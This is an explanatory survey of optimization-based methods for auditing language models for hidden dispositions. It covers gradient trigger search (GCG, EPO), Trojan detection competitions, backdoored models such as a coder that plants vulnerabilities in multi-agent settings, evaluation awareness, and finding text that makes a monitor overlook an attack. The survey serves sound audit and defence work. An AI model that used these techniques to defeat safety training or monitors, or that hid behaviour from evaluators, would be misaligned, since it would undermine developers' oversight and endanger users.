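# Optimization-based elicitation as a tool for auditing hidden dispositions in language models

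## What an alignment audit looks for, and how attack methods can serve it

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behavior, which developers usually carry out before they release the model. Auditors mostly work by prompting the model under investigation, called the target model, with questions and tasks, then reading its replies for signs of deception, sabotage or unintended loyalties. The weak point is coverage, because an evaluation detects only what its designers built it to measure, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes. Auditors may miss a behavior that occurs only in one narrow kind of situation if the designers didn't think to test it.

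Research on adversarial attacks offers a way around this. An attacker who wants a model to fail can use an algorithm that tries variations, keeps the ones that bring the failure closer, and repeats. Auditors can run the same kind of search to find out whether a model has a suspected behavior and what triggers it. Getting a model to show a behavior or ability that it does not show by default is called elicitation, and it is optimization-based when an algorithm runs the search.

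### Prompts, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, describe the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, a program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its $n$ tokens:

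$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

So a prompt leads to a distribution over replies, and to a single reply only under special conditions such as greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. Chat services usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A reply that the model gives once in 100,000 draws is still part of the distribution, but an auditor who draws ten times will almost certainly miss it.

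These probabilities depend on two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. Training adjusts the weights, which number in the billions in a large model and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are vectors that the model computes from the text, layer by layer, and they change with every token. Someone with only a chat window can't see either set, but a developer can read and overwrite both, and several audit methods depend on that access.

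### A disposition that testing misses

Suppose a coding model writes sound code in every test but inserts a security hole whenever the prompt contains evidence that the code will go into a live product. This model has a hidden disposition, which is a stable tendency, not shown or admitted in ordinary testing, to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The disposition is also a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present in the input. If the model can tell tests from real work even when nobody labels them, it also has evaluation awareness, and the auditor has to disguise the tests better.

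*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes models with three kinds of trigger: a rare token, a prefix with a certain meaning, and a specific subject area. To find a rare token, a search over text has to hit one exact string. The insecure coder's trigger is a meaning that thousands of different sentences carry, and a search needs to find only one of them. However, the auditor can't tell from one sentence alone which part of its meaning triggered the behavior.

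A model much like this imaginary coder exists. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by training it further on 2,520 examples. The examples paired prompts describing a single assistant with secure code, and prompts describing several AI agents passing work to one another with code containing one vulnerability. On 18 programming tasks kept out of training, automatic checkers found a vulnerability in none of the 108 single-agent runs and in practically all of the multi-agent ones, so auditors who tested the model only as a direct assistant would have found nothing wrong. Wang and Mannby then tested what triggered the vulnerabilities. Filling a single-agent prompt with multi-agent jargon produced none. When a multi-agent prompt promised human review, 105 of 108 runs still contained one. The model was therefore responding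 to the described arrangement, not to particular words or a lack of oversight.

Wang and Mannby's backdoor is a planted behavior, one that researchers train into a model on purpose so that they can check an audit against a known answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection, with 14 behaviors planted in a set of 56 models, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. Some early versions revealed their planted behavior when asked, so the researchers trained the models further to prevent this. Planted behaviors have a drawback as test material. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that being able to train such a backdoor into a model is no evidence that one would arise by accident.

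Nearly every competent coding model has the capability to write a vulnerable database query if a user asks for one. The auditor of the insecure coder wants to know the model's propensity to do so, meaning how likely it is to write one over a stated range of situations. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* (2024) quotes a definition of propensity from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior: "the tendency of a system to express one behavior over another." Apollo's example is GPT-3.5, which usually refused requests for harmful content, although jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) showed that it could produce such content.

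The range of situations has to be stated because the usual propensity score is a single number that shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. This makes the score especially unreliable for a model with a backdoor. If the insecure coder misbehaves on every prompt that mentions a live product and on no others, and one test prompt in a thousand mentions a live product, its score is 0.1%. If half the prompts mention one, its score is 50%. They also warn that such scores can confuse propensity with capability when tasks vary in difficulty. A model that isn't capable enough to hide a vulnerability in working code would look safer than it is.

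### The common form of the search

Optimization-based methods look very different in practice, but most of them fit one template. Let $x$ be an ordinary request, such as a request for a login page. Let $z$ be an intervention, chosen from a set $Z$ of interventions that the auditor allows, and let $p_z$ be the distribution over replies with the intervention in place. The search looks for

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z \in Z}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_z(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,s(x, y)\,\big] - \lambda\, c(z)$$

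Here $s$ scores how strongly a reply shows the suspected behavior (a security scanner could supply this score for the insecure coder), $c$ penalizes interventions that are large or unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Some methods replace the penalty with hard limits on $Z$.

Jones and colleagues published a version for text in 2023. They searched for a prompt and an output together, maximizing an auditing objective $\phi(x, o)$ on the condition that the model, decoding greedily, completes prompt $x$ with output $o$. The auditor chooses $\phi$ to match the suspected behavior. To look for a model switching languages without reason, they added a score for French in the prompt to a score for English in the output. For the insecure coder, one could add a score for a harmless request to a score for vulnerable code. Their algorithm, which uses gradients to swap one token at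 a time, found hundreds of toxic completions about celebrities in GPT-2, and prompts that made GPT-2 fail often made the larger GPT-3 fail in similar ways. The French search returned prompts such as "faire affluent lieu versdu," which is made mostly of French pieces but means nothing. The search optimizes the score as written, so it can return prompts that score well but aren't what the auditor wanted.

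### Triggers that no search over text can reach

Even a perfect search over text cannot find some triggers. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard example in 2019, using RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that a security company had published as a factoring challenge and nobody had factored. A model could behave well until its input contains the factors and badly from then on. Even an adversary who understands the model completely cannot write the triggering prompt without factoring the number, yet someone may publish the factors one day and trigger the bad behavior. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) generalizes the point to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A more ordinary possible trigger is a date far in the future, which the model could infer from the web text it reads.

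Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing a concrete one. Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048." Christiano set two conditions for a useful class of pseudo-inputs. A good model must still be able to behave acceptably on all of them without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if any exists. These conditions conflict, because allowing more pseudo-inputs makes the adversary's search easier but acceptable behavior harder. If the adversary may propose "inputs that make this model want to kill everyone," it can defeat every model, including good ones.

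Hubinger preferred a weighting to a ban. Treat a pseudo-input as a predicate $\alpha$ that is true of some inputs and false of others, and approximate the chance of unacceptable behavior in deployment by

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha(x)\big), \qquad x \sim \text{deployment}$$

Far-fetched predicates then do no harm, because their first factor is close to zero. If 30% of a coding model's real prompts mention a live product and the model inserts a security hole in 97% of those cases, the two factors multiply to about 0.29. The expression never exceeds the true probability of misbehavior, and it is exact when some predicate picks out precisely the inputs on which the model misbehaves. The second factor is hard to estimate because nobody can sample replies to a prompt they can't write. Someone has to work out from the model's internals what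 it would do, and Hubinger concluded that the scheme's success depends on tools for reading those internals. Christiano and Hubinger wanted to use the scheme in training, with a penalty for each failure the adversary found, whereas an audit uses only the search.

### Searching somewhere other than the prompt

An auditor can apply a relaxed search to a model's activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, a 2022 proposal, Adam Jermyn imagines an adversary, the Surgeon, that edits the target's activations while the target runs. The Surgeon only needs to find the internal switch that the factors of RSA-2048 would flip, not the factors themselves. A common edit is a steering vector, a fixed vector that the auditor adds to the activations. Jermyn noted that the Surgeon wins too easily, because it can make a model output the word "kill" by pushing the last layer toward that word, whatever the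 model's dispositions. He therefore proposed to bar it from the last few layers, let it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each change. A commenter replied that if the switch flips only at a very high value, tight caps could force the Surgeon to search for the right combination of small changes, which might be as hard as factoring the number.

The same dilemma arises when auditors change a model's weights. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a small share of the weights on blatant examples of a suspected behavior and compare how readily the model and a set of controls take it up. If they train too few weights, the model learns nothing, but if they train too many, models that never had the behavior also learn it and the difference between the models disappears.

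A third option is to train an investigator, a second language model that writes prompts for the target and learns from the replies. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) takes this approach. The $z$ in its search is the investigator's whole policy for turning a description of a behavior into a prompt. The search requires a lot of computation, but it happens once, during training, and the trained investigator can then handle new behaviors with little extra computation.

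The auditor can also leave the prompt and the model alone and change how the program draws tokens. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes a method, LogitTilt, that mixes two next-token distributions: the target's ordinary one, and the one it has when it is conditioned on the behavior. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* needs no description of the behavior. It compares the target's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) with those of the same model before its last round of training, and exaggerates the difference:

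$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

If the last round of training raised the probability of a token that opens a security hole from 0.1% to 1%, the formula with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies it by ten again, to about 10% before rescaling. A failure too rare to observe becomes common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) runs the comparison in the opposite direction, away from the fine-tuned model, which suits failures that fine-tuning suppressed.

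None of these methods requires the auditor to know the trigger. They differ in how much of the behavior the auditor must already suspect and what access to the model they need.

| What the search varies | Access | What the auditor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Weights, to compute gradients; replies alone for slower trial and error | The behavior, well enough to score it |
| Activations | The model's internals while it runs | The behavior, or nothing if the search rewards any large change in the model's computation |
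| Weights | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers | The behavior, with examples |
| An investigator's policy | Replies; in some versions also token probabilities | A description of the behavior |
| Sampling of replies | Token probabilities, and for amplification those of an earlier version too | A description for LogitTilt; nothing for amplification |

Outside auditors often have only the replies. A developer has everything in the middle column, but may not know what to look for.

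### Is the find real, and does it matter in ordinary use?

An audit that reports a problem in every model is worthless, and audits can come close to doing this. Wang and Mannby gave a strong language model, the auditor, 36 unlabeled outputs from their backdoored model and asked whether a hidden policy was present. It answered yes in all ten runs, but it also answered yes in nine of ten runs on the clean original model. Those nine answers are false positives, reports of a hidden disposition that the model does not have. The researchers detected them only because they ran the same procedure on a reference model, a comparable model without the suspected behavior. A more demanding question distinguished the two models far better, with the auditor naming the correct trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. The test used only one pair of models and a backdoor that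 fires almost every time, so the difference may well be smaller in subtler cases.

Optimization makes false positives more likely because the search pushes toward a positive result. Li and colleagues found that some of their investigators settled on prompts of the form "repeat after me," followed by the text they were supposed to elicit. These prompts get full scores but show only that the target follows instructions.

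Even a behavior that the reference model does not share may have little bearing on ordinary use. Suppose a search finds a paragraph of gibberish that leads the insecure coder, and only the insecure coder, to write a vulnerable query. This is evidence that the models differ, but no customer will type that paragraph, so the first factor in Hubinger's product is practically zero. If the method alters the activations, the weights or the sampling, auditors must also check that the reply is on-policy, meaning that the unmodified model would produce it with non-negligible probability. *BLOOM-WILT* reports a measurement of this for LogitTilt. At a raised sampling temperature (more randomness in the draws), the average output probability was 51.6%, against 51.4% for ordinary sampling, and the behavior still appeared at a rate of 97.6%. That is a good result, but an arithmetic average can hide a few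 very improbable tokens, and one such token may be enough to turn a safe query into a vulnerable one.

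## Searching for trigger text with gradients

An auditor who suspects a model of a particular kind of misbehavior still has to find the text that triggers it. For example, the auditor might suspect that the insecure coder pastes user input straight into database queries, but not know which prompts lead it to do so. Trying prompts by hand covers very few of the possibilities, since 20 tokens added to a prompt, from a vocabulary of 32,000, can take about $10^{90}$ forms. An auditor who has the model's weights can use gradients to find which small changes to a prompt are worth trying. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), as an attack on the safety training of chat models.

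### How greedy coordinate gradient search works

The auditor first turns the suspicion into a target output $y^{*}$, for example the opening of a vulnerable query. The search then looks for a prompt $x$ that lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y^{*}_i \mid x, y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model replies with the target, so a loss of zero means the target is certain.

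A single fixed output represents a behavior only crudely. A classifier that judges whole replies would come closer to what the auditor means, but Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, give two reasons why it makes a poor objective. Gradients cannot pass back through sampled tokens, and a yes-or-no verdict stays the same while a prompt gets closer to success. Zou and colleagues therefore target only the first words of a compliant reply, expecting a model that has started to comply to continue. That often works, but Straznickas and colleagues saw Llama-2 models open with the forced promise to help and then refuse in the same sentence, so an auditor has to read the whole reply even when the loss is close to zero.

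Each round of the search has four steps. The numbers are the settings Zou and colleagues used in their comparisons, which ran for 500 rounds with 20 adjustable tokens.

1. Run the model on the request, the adjustable tokens and the target. Compute the loss and its gradient at each adjustable position.
2. From the gradient, estimate how the loss would change for every possible swap of one token. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
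3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the resulting 5,120.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered prompts and adopt the one with the lowest actual loss.

The estimate in step 2 relies on the fact that a model represents each token as a vector, its embedding. Let $e_{\text{now}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_v$ that of a candidate $v$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. To first order,

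$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_v - e_{\text{now}}) \cdot g$$

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for an older method related to GCG. For GCG itself, Zou and colleagues take the gradient with respect to a vector that marks which token is present, and this ranks the candidates in the same order. A single backward pass gives $g$ at every position, which is enough to estimate the effect of all 640,000 possible swaps.

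Suppose embeddings had two components instead of thousands. The current token is "the", the loss is 6.0, and $g = (-1.0,\ 0.5)$.

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| tea | (0.1, 0.9) | +0.3 | 6.3 | not run |
| Monday | (1.2, 0.3) | −1.1 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| live | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

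For "live", the difference between the embeddings is $(0.7, -0.4)$, and its product with $g$ is $-0.7 - 0.2 = -0.9$. The estimate rules out "tea" and puts "Monday" first. The auditor then runs the model on both remaining candidates and finds that "live" is better, so the search adopts it. The probability of the target rises from about 0.25% to 1%. Step 4 is necessary because the estimate can be wrong, as it was about "Monday". It assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, which holds for tiny changes to an embedding but not for a jump to another word.

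Small choices in the algorithm matter a great deal. AutoPrompt, a predecessor from 2020, picks one position per round and tries swaps only there, while GCG lets all positions compete. With the same number of trials, GCG got the chat model Vicuna-7B to output an exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. Straznickas and colleagues later tuned the settings and cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one GPU. They also changed the loss. Under greedy decoding a forced output fails at its weakest token, so they replaced the sum of the per-token losses $\ell_i$ with a soft maximum:

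$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big)$$

When $\omega$ is large, this expression is close to the largest $\ell_i$, so the search focuses mainly on the token where the model is most likely to depart from the target.

A trigger that works with only one request may work because of something particular to that request. To find one that works more widely, Zou and colleagues sum the losses over many requests and search for a single string that lowers the total. They add each new request only after the string succeeds on the earlier ones.

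### Why the results are gibberish, and what readability costs

GCG typically returns a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of several languages. The loss doesn't reward readable text, and hardly any sequences of 20 tokens are readable, so the prompts with the lowest loss are nearly always nonsense. Swapping one token at a time makes this worse, because turning one sensible sentence into another this way usually produces broken sentences in between. The final string gives the auditor little idea of which real situations are dangerous.

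Evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) adds a penalty for improbable text. In the version that Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, build on, the search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

where $m$ is the length of the prompt. The second part, without the $\lambda$, is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. With $\lambda = 0$ the objective is GCG's. EPO uses many values of $\lambda$ at once and keeps the best prompt for each, so that a run ends with a whole series of prompts, from strong and unreadable to weak and fluent.

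Graham and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a task where the prompt had to activate a chosen feature inside the model. They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. Most of GCG's output fell outside that range, and EPO's best prompt beat GCG's on 92% of the features. GPT-4o, given a description of the feature and examples of text that activated it, wrote fluently but did worse than EPO on 97% of the features. The researchers then tried two ways of combining a language model with EPO. In one, GPT-4o rewrites EPO's candidates every 50 rounds and the gradient search continues from the rewrites. In the other, a second model keeps the tokens that contribute most and fills in the rest. Both did better than plain EPO on most features. Investigator models avoid the problem altogether by writing prompts in ordinary language from the start.

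A search can lower cross-entropy without making the text more fluent. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy closely tracked human ratings of fluency (a rank correlation of 0.94 over 80 examples), but very low values can simply mean that the text repeats itself. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that their optimized prompts read worse than ordinary text with the same cross-entropy.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Competition

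The methods above search for any text that produces the target output, which may not be the trigger that someone planted. A 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference measured both whether participants found text that worked and whether they found the planted triggers. The organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to contain 1,000 backdoors each. Every backdoor paired a trigger, usually an innocent-looking sentence, with a target string such as a harmful terminal command. Each of the 100 target strings had ten triggers. Participants received the weights, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 in at most two days of computation on a high-end GPU. *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the competition's website, lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger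 one.

The organizers scored two things, both with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. One score compared the output that a submitted trigger produced with the target string. The other, recall, compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted triggers $X$,

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\ \max_{x \in X}\ \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

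Maloyan and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Forced the planted output | Recovered the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| The 2023 algorithm of Jones and colleagues | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winners forced nearly every planted output, but their guesses at the triggers scored no better than random sentences, which score above zero only because they share some words with the real triggers. No other team guessed the triggers more accurately. The public version of GCG scored under 7% on forcing the planted outputs, so an audit that finds nothing with default settings is weak evidence that nothing was planted.

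More computation would probably not have closed the gap. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, started GCG at the planted triggers themselves. It stayed at only about a third of them and moved from the rest to nearby strings that forced the output more strongly. The loss therefore does not single out the planted trigger, and a better optimizer will only move away from it faster. The team tried several other objectives that might favor the planted triggers, but none worked. Searches for one target also went much faster when they started from the known trigger of an unrelated target, sometimes finishing in one to three rounds, but the team had no firm explanation for this.

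Forcing an output isn't even good evidence of a backdoor. Zou and colleagues had forced exact strings out of Vicuna and Llama-2 models that had no planted backdoors. Straznickas and colleagues also point out that the participants had advantages an auditor would lack, including the exact list of bad outputs and the original model from before the tampering. They expected that detecting whether a model has a backdoor would be much easier than recovering the trigger, but later evidence on detection is discouraging too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research program, reports that all detectors in an October 2024 round on language models scored below 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5.

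### Finding planted triggers by comparing sibling models

A second competition, in 2024, produced some exact matches. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes five copies of Llama-2-7B that the organizers trained to refuse harmful requests, each with its own backdoor string that switched the refusals off when added to any harmful request. Participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each copy that made its replies as harmful as possible. A separate reward model gave more harmful replies lower scores, and the final score was the sum of the averages for the five copies. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 submissions reached −33.4 and the second −29.7.

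Both of these teams started by comparing the models with one another. They reasoned that training on a backdoor would shift the embeddings of the tokens in its trigger, and that each model had a different trigger. For every pair of models, the winning team ranked all tokens by the distance between their two embeddings. A model's candidate tokens were those that ranked in the top 1,000 in its comparisons with all four other models. This cut the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, few enough for a simple random search. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the second trigger, the embeddings revealed only four fragments, and the runner-up guessed the rest from the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

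The winning team also tried a gradient-guided search, which for one model found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made the replies more harmful (−7.1 against −5.2). The runner-up's method found the exact trigger for this model and so scored worse on it than the winning team. The third-placed team combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, without comparing sibling models. It scored −20.4 and made little progress on one of the five models.

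Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor will rarely have such sibling models. The backdoors were also unusually strong because the organizers had poisoned 25% of the training data, though 5% is enough for an attack to work.

### The same gap in larger models

The largest models in both competitions had about 7 billion parameters. Discussing the 2023 results, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between forcing and recovering grows with model size, because a larger model has more ways to store a trigger. This is a hypothesis, but a 2026 puzzle offers some evidence on how well the search works on much larger models. The trading firm Jane Street released a small warm-up model and three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, without disclosing the triggers or the behaviors.

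zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, recounts an attempt with a partner to solve it. They first guessed at each behavior by exaggerating the differences between the backdoored weights and the original ones, then used GCG to search for text that produced it. On the warm-up model this worked well. The exaggerated model kept writing out the digits of the golden ratio, and GCG, starting from random tokens, arrived at strings about pi. These strings worked on their own but often failed when a question followed, so the pair repeated the search with several questions at once and tested the results on new ones. According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the firm later revealed that the trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and that general mentions of pi often set the model off too. The backdoor was broader than intended, which made it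 easier to hit.

A GCG run on the large models took less than an hour on rented hardware. The pair had to exclude about 2% of the vocabulary and check every candidate, because some token sequences change when converted to text and back, which means a user could never type them. The search returned mostly unreadable strings that made each model repeat a particular word endlessly. Two controls looked reassuring, since GCG couldn't find comparable strings when the pair swapped the suspected outputs between models, and it found no reliable ones on the original DeepSeek-V3.

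Even so, the string for the first model was not the trigger. Jane Street's answer was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, and only three people found it. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors. The controls had correctly shown that the backdoored models differed from the original and from each other, but they couldn't show that the pair had found what Jane Street planted. Another participant, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, got the same model to write insecure password checks by stating the year in the system prompt as 2025 or 2030, but not as 2026. That behavior wasn't the answer either, though an auditor might well want to know about it.

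Some newer methods have the opposite strengths to GCG, which elicits the behavior but reveals little about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a backdoored Llama-2-7B whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn what the trigger is about without seeing the behavior. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes reading one word of a trigger directly from a model's weights, where it ranked first among 49,152 tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to scan for backdoors without starting from a suspected behavior.

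### Searching for realistic contexts

Most audits need to find more than an exact planted string, because a model that no attacker has tampered with can still behave badly in some situations. *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) considers a model that behaves well in context A but would sabotage code or lie in a related context B, and in some sense "knows" this. The task is to find B given A. Anyone can check a proposed B by running the model on it, which makes the problem more concrete than trying to read the model's beliefs. One use would be to find an innocent-looking message that makes a monitoring model overlook an attack. Irving, Bloom and Korbak acknowledged that no approach worked yet.

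They also saw a problem with the definition. If a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, some context will always produce bad output, even if the model has no bad intentions. In support, a commenter cited research in which controlling a single embedding vector was enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. The commenter proposed counting only contexts after which the model keeps behaving badly, rather than slipping once. Irving replied that a strong jailbreak could cause that too. For Irving, the important question was whether the model would get into such a state by itself, on inputs no adversary had chosen, but nobody in the discussion had a precise definition of that.

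ContextBench tests how close current methods come. It has 715 tasks: 205 require text that activates a given internal feature, 500 require a new sentence in a short story that changes the model's next word, and ten involve models with backdoors. In the story tasks, a search can produce fluent text that makes the target word more likely without giving it the intended meaning. For example, one task was to make "rash" a likelier verdict on a politician's health plan, and EPO inserted a mention of shingles, which made the skin condition more likely. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO put the target word into the new sentence. A filter can block sentences that contain the target word, but it would not catch the mention of shingles.

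Recovery was poor on the backdoored models. Three models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither found the longer ones. Graham and colleagues blame the lack of partial credit, since the gradient can't guide the search if half a password has no effect on the output. EPO also failed to recover the multi-token triggers of the models from the 2024 competition.

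EPO had little success with triggers defined by their meaning, which should be easier to find than passwords. One model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that it was being audited. EPO's success rate was 0% on a test in which GPT-4o had to pick out the generated text from among three real triggers, though the researchers say this test may be too strict. Another model printed a hateful phrase when it saw news headlines from after July 2023. EPO produced fragments about Ukraine and AI chips, which are related to the trigger, but GPT-4o rated their resemblance to such headlines at only 1.1 out of 10.

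EPO often got wrong answers out of the models by other means, either by putting a second question before the real one or by giving the model a different task. An auditor who counted wrong answers would have recorded these as successes.

Graham and colleagues suspected that the model's output was too indirect a target, so they targeted its activations instead. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to detect the audit trigger, and used EPO to search for text that activated the probe. This produced text much closer to the real trigger, and it elicited the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. But the probe had learned from examples of the trigger, which an auditor who is still looking for it does not have. In 2025, Bloom had suggested avoiding this problem by first searching the model's activations, without any examples, for directions that change its behavior,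 and then searching for text that activates them.

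## Scanning a model when neither trigger nor behavior is known

Gradient searches for trigger text need a suspected output as their target. A company that downloads a model from a public repository may have no particular output in mind but still want to know whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem first, and had an easier version of it because a classifier can give only a limited number of answers. A scanner can treat each answer in turn as the possible goal of a backdoor and search for a trigger that produces it. This is called trigger inversion.

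### Finding the class that is too easy to reach

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) bases its test for backdoors on the size of the trigger. Making a classifier label all other traffic signs as speed limits normally requires a large change to the images. If an attacker has trained the classifier to label any image with a small white square as a speed limit, adding the square is enough. The target class of a backdoor should therefore need a much smaller change than the other classes.

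To find the smallest change for a class $t$, the scanner searches over a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ measures how far its output is from $t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The scanner adjusts $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of the altered images are classified as $t$. Pixel values vary continuously, so ordinary gradient descent works without the token swaps that text requires.

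The result is one trigger size $S_t$ for each class. Wang and colleagues then compute an anomaly index:

$$A_t = \frac{|S_t - \text{median}(S)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}_t\,|S_t - \text{median}(S)|$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

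Suppose the smallest triggers for the ten classes of a digit classifier cover 12, 58, 61, 66, 70, 74, 79, 83, 90 and 97 pixels. The median is 72, and the median distance from it is 11, which gives a denominator of about 16.3. The class with the 12-pixel trigger has an index of 60/16.3, or about 3.7, so the scanner flags it. The class with the next smallest trigger, at 58 pixels, has an index of about 0.9.

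All six backdoored models in the experiments had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In four of the six, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the planted one. In the other two, both face recognizers, it was in a different place and far smaller (in one case 311 pixels instead of 3,481), though it activated the same neurons as the planted trigger. So even with images, a search can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger.

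On a third face recognizer, which could identify 1,283 people, the scanner correctly flagged the backdoor's target but also flagged 23 people who weren't targets. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the other 1,282 people would fall below the threshold by chance. Wang and colleagues considered these false alarms harmless because it was easier to make the classifier misidentify faces as those 23 people than as the rest, and its users might want to know that.

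### Natural triggers in clean models

The test assumes that a class is unusually easy to reach only if an attacker has made it so. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample from a clean bird classifier. A 25-by-25-pixel patch made it label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, because the patch contained what looks like a junco's eyes and beak. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the same effect with Neural Cleanse, whose reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane.

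Such natural triggers are common. In one round of the TrojAI scanning competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. One of these models had to distinguish two blue octagonal traffic signs that differed only in a small central symbol. A scanner called ABS reported a backdoor because drawing one symbol over the other changed the model's answer, even though the answer should change in that case. A stricter size limit doesn't solve the problem, because the planted triggers in that round covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the clean models.

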